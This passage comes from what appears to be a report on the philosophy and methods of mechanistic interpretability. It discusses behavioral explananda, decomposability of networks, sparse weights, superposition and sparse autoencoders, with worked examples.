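where H(*M*) is the uncertainty about the model's output, in bits, and H(*M* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once the rule has made its prediction. If half the prompts in a set send a model into a loop and a rule predicts which half without error, the rule supplies one bit per output. For a model with no randomness, a complete copy of the model would remove all the uncertainty and explain nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore prefer the rule that minimizes

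(length of the rule's description) + α × H(*M* | *B*),

where α sets how much accuracy counts against simplicity.

Probably nobody will calculate these quantities for everything a language model might write, and most of their argument doesn't use them. The definition is still useful because the result depends on the distribution of inputs. A rule can be informative about news articles but worthless on gibberish, so a claim about a behavior is incomplete until someone says which inputs it covers. Such a rule is also a phenomenal model in Siegel and Craver's sense.

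Holtzman and colleagues argue that sorting a network's behaviors helps researchers look inside it. After researchers reported in 2019 that transformers copy from their context, others found attention heads that do the copying, and this work led to the discovery of induction heads. As a contrast, they cite the finding that vectors inside large language models tend to point in similar directions. Many researchers took this for a defect and tried to correct it, but later work suggests that it may be harmless or even helpful. Without a behavior to explain, researchers had little basis for judging whether it mattered. Holtzman and colleagues chose these two examples to support their position, but the examples fit the earlier point that a component's relevance depends on the phenomenon.

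### Prompts as experiments

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, use this argument to defend prompting as a research method. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for wording that gets the best result on a task, from prompt science, in which researchers vary prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what a model does. For example, adding "let's think step by step" to a math problem raised models' scores, an effect that, like the spacing effect, still needs explaining.

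A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues reported that a language model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. The model also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. A program that simply moved letters along the alphabet would work equally well in either direction and at any distance, so these failures are evidence that the model was not running one. Newer models, which often write out intermediate steps before answering, may no longer fail in this way, but the same reasoning would apply to whatever they do get wrong.

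Holtzman and Tan relate prompting and interpretability to the three levels that David Marr proposed for studying information-processing systems. In their account, prompting works best at the computational level, which concerns what a system does and why. Interpretability works best at the implementation level, and the two meet at the algorithmic level in between. This division is reasonable. They also claim that interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had. That claim is harder to assess, because they support it with successes of prompting and do not count the explorations that led nowhere.

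### Where a model goes wrong

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosophy of mechanisms to argue that opposing mechanistic research to behavioral research is misleading, because researchers who ablate a component already judge its role by the change in behavior. They would like interpretability researchers to use behavior more widely by mapping what models do in edge cases, identifying patterns in how performance breaks down, and testing for the "signatures" of particular algorithms. A signature is a pattern of successes and failures that one algorithm would produce and its rivals would not. Taylor and colleagues described testing for signatures in 2022 as a method for comparing biological and artificial intelligence.

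Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, looked for a signature of this kind in how language models add numbers. People who add on paper start with the units and carry to the left, but a language model that produces one digit at a time has to start with the leftmost digit. To get the first digit of 147 + 255 right, it has to account for a carry from the units, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and so produces a carry into the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models look only one digit ahead. This is enough if the tens digits add up to 8 or less, which never produces a carry into the hundreds, or to 10 or more, which always does. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, and a model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess.

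They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two language models that produce numbers digit by digit, on five sets of 100 sums.

| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Carry into the hundreds | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | No | Usually right |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | No, though the units produce a carry | Usually right |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes | Usually right |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes, because the units produce a carry | Often wrong |
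| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | Often wrong |

The last row is the most informative. If the models had trouble with carries in general, they would have done well on 256 + 142, which has none, and poorly on 252 + 163. They did the opposite, as one-digit lookahead predicts.

The models' overall accuracy is weaker evidence than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They reason that the tens digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and that a model with one-digit lookahead has to guess only when the sum is 9. They therefore predict that it will get the first digit right (18 + 0.5) / 19 of the time, or 97.4 percent. The models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 percent on 5,000 sums. But this prediction treats the 19 sums as equally common, when 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. For random numbers, the prediction should be about 95 percent (.9 + .1 × .5). Gemma scored 98.0 percent when the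 prompt included a solved example, which would mean that it got at least 80 percent of the uncertain cases right. Guessing would get only about half of them right, so Gemma may have had some information about the units digits.

Two further tests support the general idea. Llama-3-8B produces numbers in blocks of three digits, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums. Its accuracy fell sharply on the last digit of the first block when a carry had to travel from two places further to the right. In the second test, they increased the number of terms from 2 to 11. With more terms the carry can be larger, so the next column alone determines it less often. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma fell roughly as predicted, though somewhat further with eight or more terms. All three models are small, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger ones look further ahead.

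Their hypothesis came partly from the models' internals. They had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the later digits of the answer from the activations of Mistral and Gemma as these models produced the first digit. The probes identified the middle digit much more accurately than the last, which they got right less than 24 percent of the time. This result suggested the limit on lookahead, which the researchers then tested with the five sets of sums.

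Errors are also useful for comparing models with people. *CogBattery* (2026) reports results for 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, alongside human results. Models and people often showed effects in the same direction but made different errors. A psychologist who looked only at the direction of the effects might conclude that a model shows the human phenomenon, and then search inside the model for a mechanism to explain human errors that it doesn't make.

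### One behavior, many algorithms

A common argument for looking inside a network with mechanistic interpretability, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, is that many algorithms can produce the same input-output behavior. For instance, small transformers that learn addition on a clock face can learn different methods. This is a good reason not to infer a network's algorithm from a high score. If two algorithms give the same output for every possible input, no prompt will distinguish them.

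But algorithms that agree on most inputs can differ on a few, and researchers can look for those inputs. Ordinary addition and one-digit lookahead give the same first digit for 252 + 163 but may differ on 246 + 155. The argument therefore counts much more against a behavioral score than against evidence from inputs where the candidate algorithms disagree.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compared the predictions of 12 language models with those of a range of known methods in 75 versions of a task. Each language model saw a sequence of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step, and had to predict how the sequence continued. No single method matched the language models in every version, but the comparison narrowed the plausible candidates to three classes of algorithm. To find out which of these the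 models used, the researchers had to examine and intervene on the models' activations.

We can learn even less about a network's parts from its behavior. A model's errors in addition suggest which digits it uses to produce the first digit of the answer, but not which attention heads collect those digits or where the network adds them.

### Grouping tasks by their scores

Researchers can also sort tasks statistically, by checking whether the models that do well on one task also do well on another. In this invented example, four models take four tests.

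| Model | Completing names | Completing quotations | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 86 | 90 | 80 |
| Q | 88 | 84 | 40 | 36 |
| R | 50 | 44 | 88 | 82 |
| S | 52 | 46 | 42 | 34 |

Scores on names and quotations rise and fall together, with a correlation above .99, and so do scores on addition and subtraction. The correlation between either of the first two tests and either of the last two is very close to zero. Two abilities, rather than four, seem enough to account for the table, and one might label them "copying" and "arithmetic".

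Factor analysis finds such groups in larger tables. It treats the score of model *i* on task *j* as

*s*ᵢⱼ = Σ_c θᵢ_c λⱼ_c + εᵢⱼ,

where each *c* is a factor, θᵢ_c is the model's level on that factor, λⱼ_c is the task's loading (how much the task depends on the factor), and εᵢⱼ is whatever is particular to that score. Psychologists developed the method for people's test results. Burnell and colleagues applied it to 29 language models in 2023, and others have since used larger tables.

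Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. A task's format is evidently a poor guide to which other tasks share its factor. For example, TriviaQA and GPQA are both question-answering benchmarks, but GPQA belongs to a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA to one for understanding long documents. Some dissimilar tasks share a factor, such as symbolic arithmetic and a summarization task, perhaps because both demand exactness.

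The factors are less definite than their names suggest. Language models proposed the names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Researchers could also rotate the factors into different ones that fit the correlations equally well. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number, and they call the analogy with psychological testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

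The number of factors depends on what goes into the table. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 well-known benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a dominant factor like this may mostly reflect model size rather than general intelligence, because larger models do better at nearly everything. When he included size in his own analysis of a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared.

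The invented table shows how this can happen. If we added a tiny model that scores 5 on every test and a huge one that scores 99 on every test, the correlation between completing names and addition would rise from zero to .72, even though the original four models' scores would stay the same.

Even a correlation unrelated to size does not show that two tasks share a mechanism. The developers of P and R might have trained them on school worksheets, which contain both addition and subtraction, and each model might have learned the two with entirely separate components. The correlation would then come from the choice of training data. To find out whether P uses the same components for both, a researcher has to intervene on P, for example by ablating a component that matters for addition and checking whether performance on subtraction also drops.

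Tasks can also share a mechanism without being correlated. If every model in a sample had the same near-perfect induction heads, the heads would contribute equally to every model's scores. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it would miss the heads however many tasks depended on them. The groups of tasks it finds can suggest which tasks to study together and show that a new benchmark adds little to the old ones, but they cannot replace a dissociation within one model.

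### A checklist for the explanandum

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Before looking for its mechanism in a network, a researcher should be able to write down four things about it.

- Its scope, meaning the inputs on which she expects the behavior and the models she is making a claim about. For the completion of names, she might include any prompt that gives a full name once and later repeats the first name, and leave out famous people, whose surnames the model could recall from training.
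- Contrast cases, which resemble the behavior but should come out differently if she has described it correctly. A prompt with two surnames distinguishes matching a first name from copying any surname, just as 256 + 142 distinguishes trouble with carries from limited lookahead.
- Known failures, with a note on whether each belongs to the behavior or to the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of what she understands about other people's beliefs because the question confuses her, and a model may fail because of the format of a prompt. If it completes "Mirel" in a story but not in a table, the researcher should find out why before she decides that the behavior stops there.
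- A score, with the alternative answer it uses for comparison and the reason for choosing it. She should also look at the results for separate groups of prompts, since an average of 90 percent could come from a model that is right nine times in ten on every kind of prompt or from one that always fails on a tenth of them.

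## Judging whether a system can be taken apart

A researcher who has described a phenomenon can't assume that the system behind it has parts she can study one at a time. She can study them that way only if what happens inside each part is mostly due to that part rather than to everything around it. Critics of mechanistic research doubt, for several different reasons, that this is true of brains and trained networks.

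### Rooms and cubicles

In 1962 the economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate badly.

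Suppose the building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The matrix gives the coupling between each pair of cubicles, meaning how many degrees per hour one warms for each degree the other is hotter.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

If *r*ᵢⱼ is the number in row *i* and column *j*, the temperature of cubicle *i* changes at the rate

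d*T*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ (*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ).

Let *c* be the coupling between rooms, here 0.01. Solving the equations shows that a temperature difference between two cubicles in one room decays as exp(−(2 + 2*c*)*t*), while a difference between the two rooms' average temperatures decays as exp(−4*ct*).

Now let A1, A2, B1 and B2 start at 30, 20, 20 and 10 degrees. Someone who ignored room B would predict that A1 will be at 25.7 degrees after an hour.

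| Coupling between rooms (*c*) | Time for a difference within a room to halve | Time for a difference between rooms to halve | A1 after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 minutes | 17 hours | 25.5° |
| 0.1 | 19 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes | 23.9° |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20.2° |

The prediction is off by only 0.2 degrees when the coupling is 0.01, and by almost 2 degrees when it is 0.1. When the coupling is 1, every wall conducts heat equally well, so the division into rooms no longer affects how heat flows. A1 then depends on each cubicle in room B as much as on A2.

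Simon concluded that each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends on them only in aggregate over long periods. For example, predicting how room A will cool overnight requires the average temperature of room B but not the temperature of each cubicle.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were very rare among all possible systems but common in nature, because complex things evolve much faster when they can be assembled from stable pieces. He also admitted that people may notice these systems mainly because they can't understand the others. His evolutionary argument is not a good reason to expect near-decomposability in neural networks, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together and no piece has to survive by itself before it joins the rest.

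### A working assumption

Bechtel and Richardson turned decomposability into a scale in 1993. Systems at one end have parts that behave the same way whatever the other parts do. In nearly decomposable systems, the parts affect each other, but each part's own makeup still mostly determines what it does. In minimally decomposable systems, the organization of the whole affects the parts so much that one may behave quite differently when researchers study it alone. At the other end, researchers can't usefully assign separate operations to separate parts. Raising *c* in the table moves the building along this scale.

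Researchers usually don't know where a system belongs on the scale when they start. Bechtel and Richardson therefore treat decomposition as a heuristic, an assumption that researchers adopt because it gives them something to test. The assumption may be wrong, but researchers can learn from how it fails.

The history of fermentation shows how a proposal about a system's parts can be useful even when it is wrong. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that a yeast extract containing no living cells could still ferment sugar, and he attributed this to a single enzyme he called zymase. Arthur Harden and William Young later separated the small molecules in such an extract from the large ones. Neither portion could ferment sugar alone, but the two could when mixed again. This result contradicted Buchner's proposal and suggested where to look next. Biochemists eventually found a long chain of enzymes that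 share small helper molecules, so that one step depends on another to restore the molecules it uses up. If Buchner had said only that fermentation was a complex property of yeast, the later experiment would have taught biochemists much less.

### Brain areas with more than one job

Some philosophers argue that the assumption fails too badly in the brain to be worth making. Burnston calls them holists in *Getting over Atomism* and identifies three properties they think rule out decomposition. What a part does can depend on events outside it, on finely timed interactions with other parts, and on the structure of the whole network. Michael Silberstein, Anthony Chemero and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers should explain such systems using their overall dynamics or network measures, such as how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node.

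Burnston accepts much of the evidence. Neuroscientists long described area MT, in the visual cortex, as representing motion, but its cells also respond to depth, and their responses predict how far away an animal will judge something to be. Nobody can divide MT into a part for motion and a part for depth, because 94 percent of its cells respond to both. MT is not unusual, since a 2010 review of imaging studies by Michael Anderson found that the average area of the cortex takes part in at least nine types of task.

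Burnston thinks this evidence refutes only what he calls atomism, the idea that each part has one function, which researchers can specify with little reference to the rest of the system. Under his weaker requirement, contextualism, researchers can decompose the brain if they can say what each part does in a given context, and if different parts change function in different ways as the context changes. MT can therefore represent motion in one context and depth in another and still count as a part.

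Simon's building illustrates the idea if we add doors between the rooms. Two rooms behave like one when the door between them is open and are nearly independent when it is shut. No single matrix describes the building, but we can predict its temperatures with a separate matrix for each arrangement of open and shut doors.

Burnston supports his case with studies of episodic memory. People learned their way around a virtual neighborhood by driving passengers from store to store. They then answered questions about which stores were closer together or which they had visited first. For both kinds of question, electrical rhythms in the medial temporal lobe (the region that includes the hippocampus) synchronized with rhythms in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. The frequency was 1 to 4 cycles per second for distance and 7 to 10 for order. The researchers used the same network measures that Rathkopf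 offers as an alternative to decomposition, but used them to propose that the medial temporal lobe has its own role, coordinating the rhythm.

Studies like this show that context-sensitivity alone doesn't make decomposition impossible. But not all of Burnston's examples are decompositions into operations. In one, monkeys reached for a target with an arm and also moved a computer cursor by controlling the activity of cells in their motor cortex. The same cells took part in both tasks, but their firing related differently to the background rhythm in each. Burnston concludes that the cells have the function of moving the arm in one context and the cursor in the other. However, it is the monkey that moves the cursor. By the test for telling a type from an operation, moving the arm and moving the cursor are both phenomena, and what the cells contribute to them is still unknown. The cells might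 even perform one operation in both tasks, just as the transistors of an adding circuit do in two different video games. Burnston rejects the proposal that each brain area performs a single abstract operation, but his evidence against it is stronger for MT than for these cells.

Explaining why a part changes its function may also require adding more of the brain to the mechanism, and explaining that addition may require adding still more. Burnston agrees that some systems may be so tightly integrated that researchers could find no place to stop adding parts. He regards whether a given system is like this as an empirical question, much as Bechtel and Richardson would.

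### Explaining without parts

Psychologists may still be able to explain what a system does if it can't be taken apart. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that a good cognitive model need not match how the underlying mechanism is organized. He relies on a form of explanation that Robert Cummins described in 1983, in which a psychologist analyzes one capacity of a system into other capacities of the same system. For example, a child's ability to do long division might consist of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, used in the right order. The whole child has each of these abilities, and the analysis doesn't specify which parts of the brain are involved.

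Craver objects that unless a model identifies real components, psychologists can't distinguish how a system actually works from how it might work. Weiskopf replies that the difference is one of evidence, and that models of capacities can also be supported by evidence. A psychologist can look for independent signs that the child can copy and multiply, and may discover that children who divide successfully do something else, which would show that the model is wrong.

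This reply is partly convincing. A child who forgets to carry when multiplying should make predictable errors in division, and finding these errors would tell us more than repeating that the child can divide. But multiplying is also something the whole child does, so the reply explains division in terms of simpler abilities without explaining how the child has those abilities. Weiskopf's argument gives researchers a way to make progress when they can't find parts, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop looking.

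### Are neural networks the right kind of thing?

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), considers the argument that trained deep networks, unlike brains, are mathematical objects and therefore not genuine mechanisms. According to Craver, a complete mechanistic explanation must specify all the causally relevant parts and operations. A network's specification doesn't describe how a machine runs it. Computers usually simulate a network by multiplying matrices, so no piece of hardware corresponds to a particular neuron or attention head.

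Rabiza replies that a description of a network's functions still constrains the hardware, because a machine can run the network only if it has enough distinct states and moves between them in the right order. Philosophers call such a description a mechanism sketch, an account that deliberately omits some structural details. He also argues that computing systems are functional mechanisms, defined by what their components do rather than by what those components are made of. A Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, has parts with functions even if nobody builds it.

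These answers are good enough for interpretability. Ablating an attention head changes a network's output whatever chip the network runs on, and a full description of the chip would rarely help a researcher explain the change. But Rabiza has shown that a network can have parts without showing that they interact weakly enough for researchers to study them separately. He concedes that large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems and that mechanistic explanations may cover only small pieces of them. In one of his main examples, researchers at OpenAI explained a family of 10 curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier with more than 5 million parameters.

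### Clusters and sparse weights

Researchers have tried to measure how modular trained networks are. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues sorted neurons into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. Trained networks usually divided into such groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for the weights a network needed for each part of a task. They found that networks often failed to reuse the same weights when a task required the same operation twice. Both studies, which predate today's large language models, suggest that training produces some grouping but doesn't necessarily lead networks to reuse parts as an engineer would.

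Later work has tried to make networks easier to take apart by changing how they are trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

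Researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which had opened it. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it to a fixed standard with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

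The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron encodes where the opening quotation mark is and another encodes which kind it is. A later attention head attends to that position and copies the kind of quotation mark to the end of the string. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely impaired performance on the circuit's task.

A small circuit can still interact strongly with the rest of the network, so its size doesn't show whether it is nearly decomposable. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets has six main components with 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. These components are easy to separate for one task, as Burnston's contextualism requires,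 but they are less isolated than Simon's rooms.

Models trained to be sparse need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

Sparse training may create parts that dense networks lack, though Gao and colleagues have some evidence against this. Their bracket circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. They also trained sparse models to match a dense one, with a way to translate activations between them. When they changed which kind of quotation mark a sparse model registered and translated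 that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. This makes it more likely that ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because of how people train them, and not only because of the tasks they perform.

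### A terabyte of weights

Even a network with clear parts might be too complicated to understand. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue along these lines in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which is a billion times less. If a model could be compressed that much, they say, developers could probably have built a much simpler one in the first place. They add that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system is most dangerous.

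Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start from large-scale patterns instead of molecules.

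The comparison of sizes is a weaker objection than it looks, because a mechanistic explanation covers one phenomenon, not the whole model. A few sentences were enough to explain the circuit that closes strings. A short explanation also doesn't imply that the model could be smaller. One sentence can explain how to use a telephone directory, but no one can shorten the directory to a sentence, because most of it is names and numbers. Similarly, two attention heads can complete repeated names by the same method whatever the names are. If much of a model's size comes from stored facts, researchers could explain how it retrieves them without listing them.

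The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation of what a model does on typical prompts may be least reliable on unusual ones, where people most need it. Mechanistic work can sometimes help. Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the bracket circuit to predict that it would fail on long lists, but that was a simple task in a small model. They expect circuits for complex behavior in more capable models to be extremely large, and acknowledge that such behavior may "fundamentally defy simple description".

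### No parts, hidden parts and too many parts

People who say a network is too complex to take apart may mean that it has no parts, that researchers can't find its parts, or that a full account of it would be too long to understand. These three claims need different evidence.

To show that a network has no parts, a critic would have to show that, however researchers group its components, the groups interact too strongly to count as separate parts. The finding that single neurons respond to unrelated things, which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite, doesn't show this, since neurons may be the wrong units. They also infer that organization matters more than individual components, because models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. But the models' behavior could equally persist because several parts do the same job.

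Parts can also exist without being findable. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If nothing happens until all ten are right, a burglar has to try about 50 billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average is about 500 tries. The dials are separate parts in both safes, but the burglar can work on them one at a time only if they click. A network with backup components can resemble the safe without clicks, because ablating one component changes nothing while another still does its job. Likewise, the months of work on DeepMind's model are evidence of how much effort the search took, but they don't show whether there was anything to find.

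If a system's description is too long for a person to read, better search methods won't help. Researchers can ask about fewer phenomena, and Gao and colleagues suggest concentrating on important ones such as deception. They can also use software to read the description, or describe the system in larger units. The comparison with meteorology supports this last option. Physicists know a great deal about air molecules, but there are far too many to follow in a forecast, so meteorologists work with fronts and pressure systems, which are also parts of the atmosphere.

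## Choosing the parts

In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He examined thin slices of cortex under a microscope and drew a border wherever the size, packing or layering of the cells changed. Bechtel recounts that Brodmann could not link his areas to mental operations but was optimistic that later researchers would be able to. They did so for some areas, finding for example that signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in area 17, at the back of the brain.

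Two patches of cortex whose cells look alike can receive input from different places, in which case they probably have different functions. When Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen mapped the visual cortex of the macaque monkey in 1991, they used the connections between areas as well as the appearance of the cells. Area MT, whose cells respond to motion and depth, appears on maps of this kind, but Brodmann had not marked it as a separate area.

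Connections are still structural, though, and an explanation needs working parts, Bechtel's term for parts that perform operations. A border in the tissue separates two working parts only if the tissue on each side does something different. Anatomy can suggest where to look for such a difference but can't show that there is one.

Chemists ran into a similar problem in explaining how yeast ferments sugar. They treated glucose with alkalis, which broke it into smaller compounds such as methylglyoxal, and asked whether yeast produced the same compounds when making alcohol. The guess was reasonable, but methylglyoxal turned out not to be on the main route, so the chemists had learned what alkalis do to glucose rather than how yeast ferments it. Any method of taking a system apart produces pieces, so researchers need separate evidence that the system works by means of those pieces.

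### What could count as a part in a network

Interpretability researchers have a record of every weight and connection in a network, which no anatomist has for a human brain, but they still have to decide what to count as a part.

Neurons are an obvious choice, because a network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron with a clear meaning may also matter little to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance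 for the task, although in later experiments, changing interpretable units did alter the network's behavior. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read the details of a task from a population of cells after excluding every cell that was selective by itself.

Attention heads are also plausible parts, since each head computes its own scores and proportions, and induction heads are a well-known success. However, several heads can share a function. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model in which one head gives most of its attention, on average, to the previous token. Interpretability researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But other heads in the same layer also give the previous token substantial attention, so ablating this one head might not stop the layer from attending to that token.

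A third candidate is a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons. If **d** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product **d** · **h** measures how much of the pattern the activation vector **h** contains. Researchers call such patterns features, but they also use "feature" for what the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the pattern and "content" for what it represents. This report uses "feature" only for the pattern.

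Features are unusual parts because they don't do anything. The weights and nonlinear functions turn some patterns into others, so a researcher who wants the parts that perform operations might prefer to divide up the weights. But there is no obvious way to divide them. A weight of 6 is the sum of 2 and 4 but also of 5 and 1, and every entry in a matrix of a million weights can be split just as freely.

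### Three features in two dimensions

The case for directions rests largely on the idea that networks represent more things than they have neurons. Suppose a network has to record whether a text is in French, whether it is a recipe and whether it is in verse, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

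If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the strengths of the three properties, the activation vector is

**h** = *x*₁**d**₁ + *x*₂**d**₂ + *x*₃**d**₃.

To find out whether the text is in French, a later layer can take the dot product of **h** with **d**₁. The dot product of two different directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, so

**d**₁ · **h** = *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₃.

The last two terms are interference from the other properties. When the interference is negative, the network can remove some of it with a ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

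| Text | Strengths | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French prose, slightly like a recipe | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| French recipe | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French recipe in verse | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single property perfectly. When two are present, it recovers them at reduced strength or misses the weaker one, and when all three are fully present, they cancel out. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the properties rarely occur together. If they occur independently and each is present in 1 percent of texts, two or more occur together in about 3 texts in 10,000. That rises to half of all texts if each property is present in half of them.

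Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a toy model that compresses its inputs and then tries to restore them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the model as

**x̂** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**),

where the columns of *W* are the directions. When the inputs are sparse enough, training often arranges these columns as a regular polygon. With five directions in two dimensions, neighbors are 72 degrees apart and interfere by +0.31. A ReLU alone doesn't remove positive interference, so the model also needs a negative bias **b**.

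Superposition would explain why neurons are so often polysemantic. The first of the two numbers in the example rises when a text is in French and falls when it is a recipe or a poem. Someone who treated that number as a part would conclude that it responds to an odd mixture of things, even though the network represents each property in a regular way. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with most pairs close to perpendicular, so they interfere much less than the directions in the example. It is still a hypothesis that large language models rely on superposition, but many researchers have adopted it and therefore look for directions.

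### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber neurons, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they represent. To do this, they train a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a larger one. The idea comes from decades of research on sparse coding.

1. The researchers run the large network on a great deal of text and record the activation vector **h** at one place, such as the output of a layer.
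2. An encoder turns each **h** into a longer list of numbers, **f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ). Each number *f*ᵢ is the strength of one feature, and the list might be 10 or 100 times as long as **h**.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation vector as **ĥ** = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**, where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. The set of directions is called a dictionary.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce the loss

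*L* = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector, so it penalizes directions that leave something out. The second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. Researchers keep every **d**ᵢ at length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the second term without changing the rebuilt vector, by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

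The example of three properties in two dimensions shows why this loss can find the right directions. One dictionary might contain the three true directions, and another might contain up, down, left and right. Both can rebuild every vector exactly, so the first term is the same for both. For a recipe that is neither French nor in verse, the first dictionary needs one feature with a strength of 1, while the second needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37. The second term is therefore smaller for the true directions, provided that most texts have only one of the properties.

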